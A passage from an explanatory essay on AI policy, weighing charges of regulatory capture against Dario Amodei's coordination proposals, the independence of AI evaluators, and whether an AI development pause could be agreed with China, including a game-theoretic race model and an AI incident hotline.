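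That invites the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* repeats the complaint that heavy requirements favour established companies. It also questions the evaluators' independence, since METR has received money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

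Amodei's essay gives the charge of capture some support, because it presents coordination as a way to gain time without losing commercial advantage. If every company must improve at the same limited speed, the leader stays ahead. Under a rule based on a danger threshold, a leader that reaches the threshold must wait until its safeguards are ready, while smaller companies can continue to catch up below it. The charge is therefore much stronger against a common speed limit than against a threshold rule. Both rules still need evaluators whom the companies cannot choose or dismiss.

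### Agreement with China

If Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind, American companies could together pause for up to six months without being overtaken, provided Chinese progress did not speed up. A longer pause would need China's agreement or some other way to slow its developers. Thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make Chinese competition a weaker objection than Amodei suggests, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's answer so far leaves this unclear, because fear of authoritarian states is only one of his reasons for opposing a pause.

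Amodei proposes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express. He also wants tighter controls on the chips China can buy. Alberto reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. Chip controls could make an agreement easier to verify by leaving fewer chips to count, but they also give China reason to think a slowdown is meant to keep it behind.

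The New Indian Express also describes a mathematical model of a two-sided race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model has four possible outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both would like to pause but don't trust each other, or the leader pauses while the other side rushes to catch up. The outcome depends on the gap between the sides, the value of winning, how bad losing control would be, and how sure the sides are that the prize exists. According to the article, the last case ends when the side that is behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but cutting that side's chip supply does not end it.

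If that is right, evidence about accidents may do more to bring about a joint halt than another round of export controls. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could give Chinese officials details of failures like the Hugging Face break-in, which they might otherwise dismiss as an American excuse to slow them down, but it cannot be used to verify a pause.
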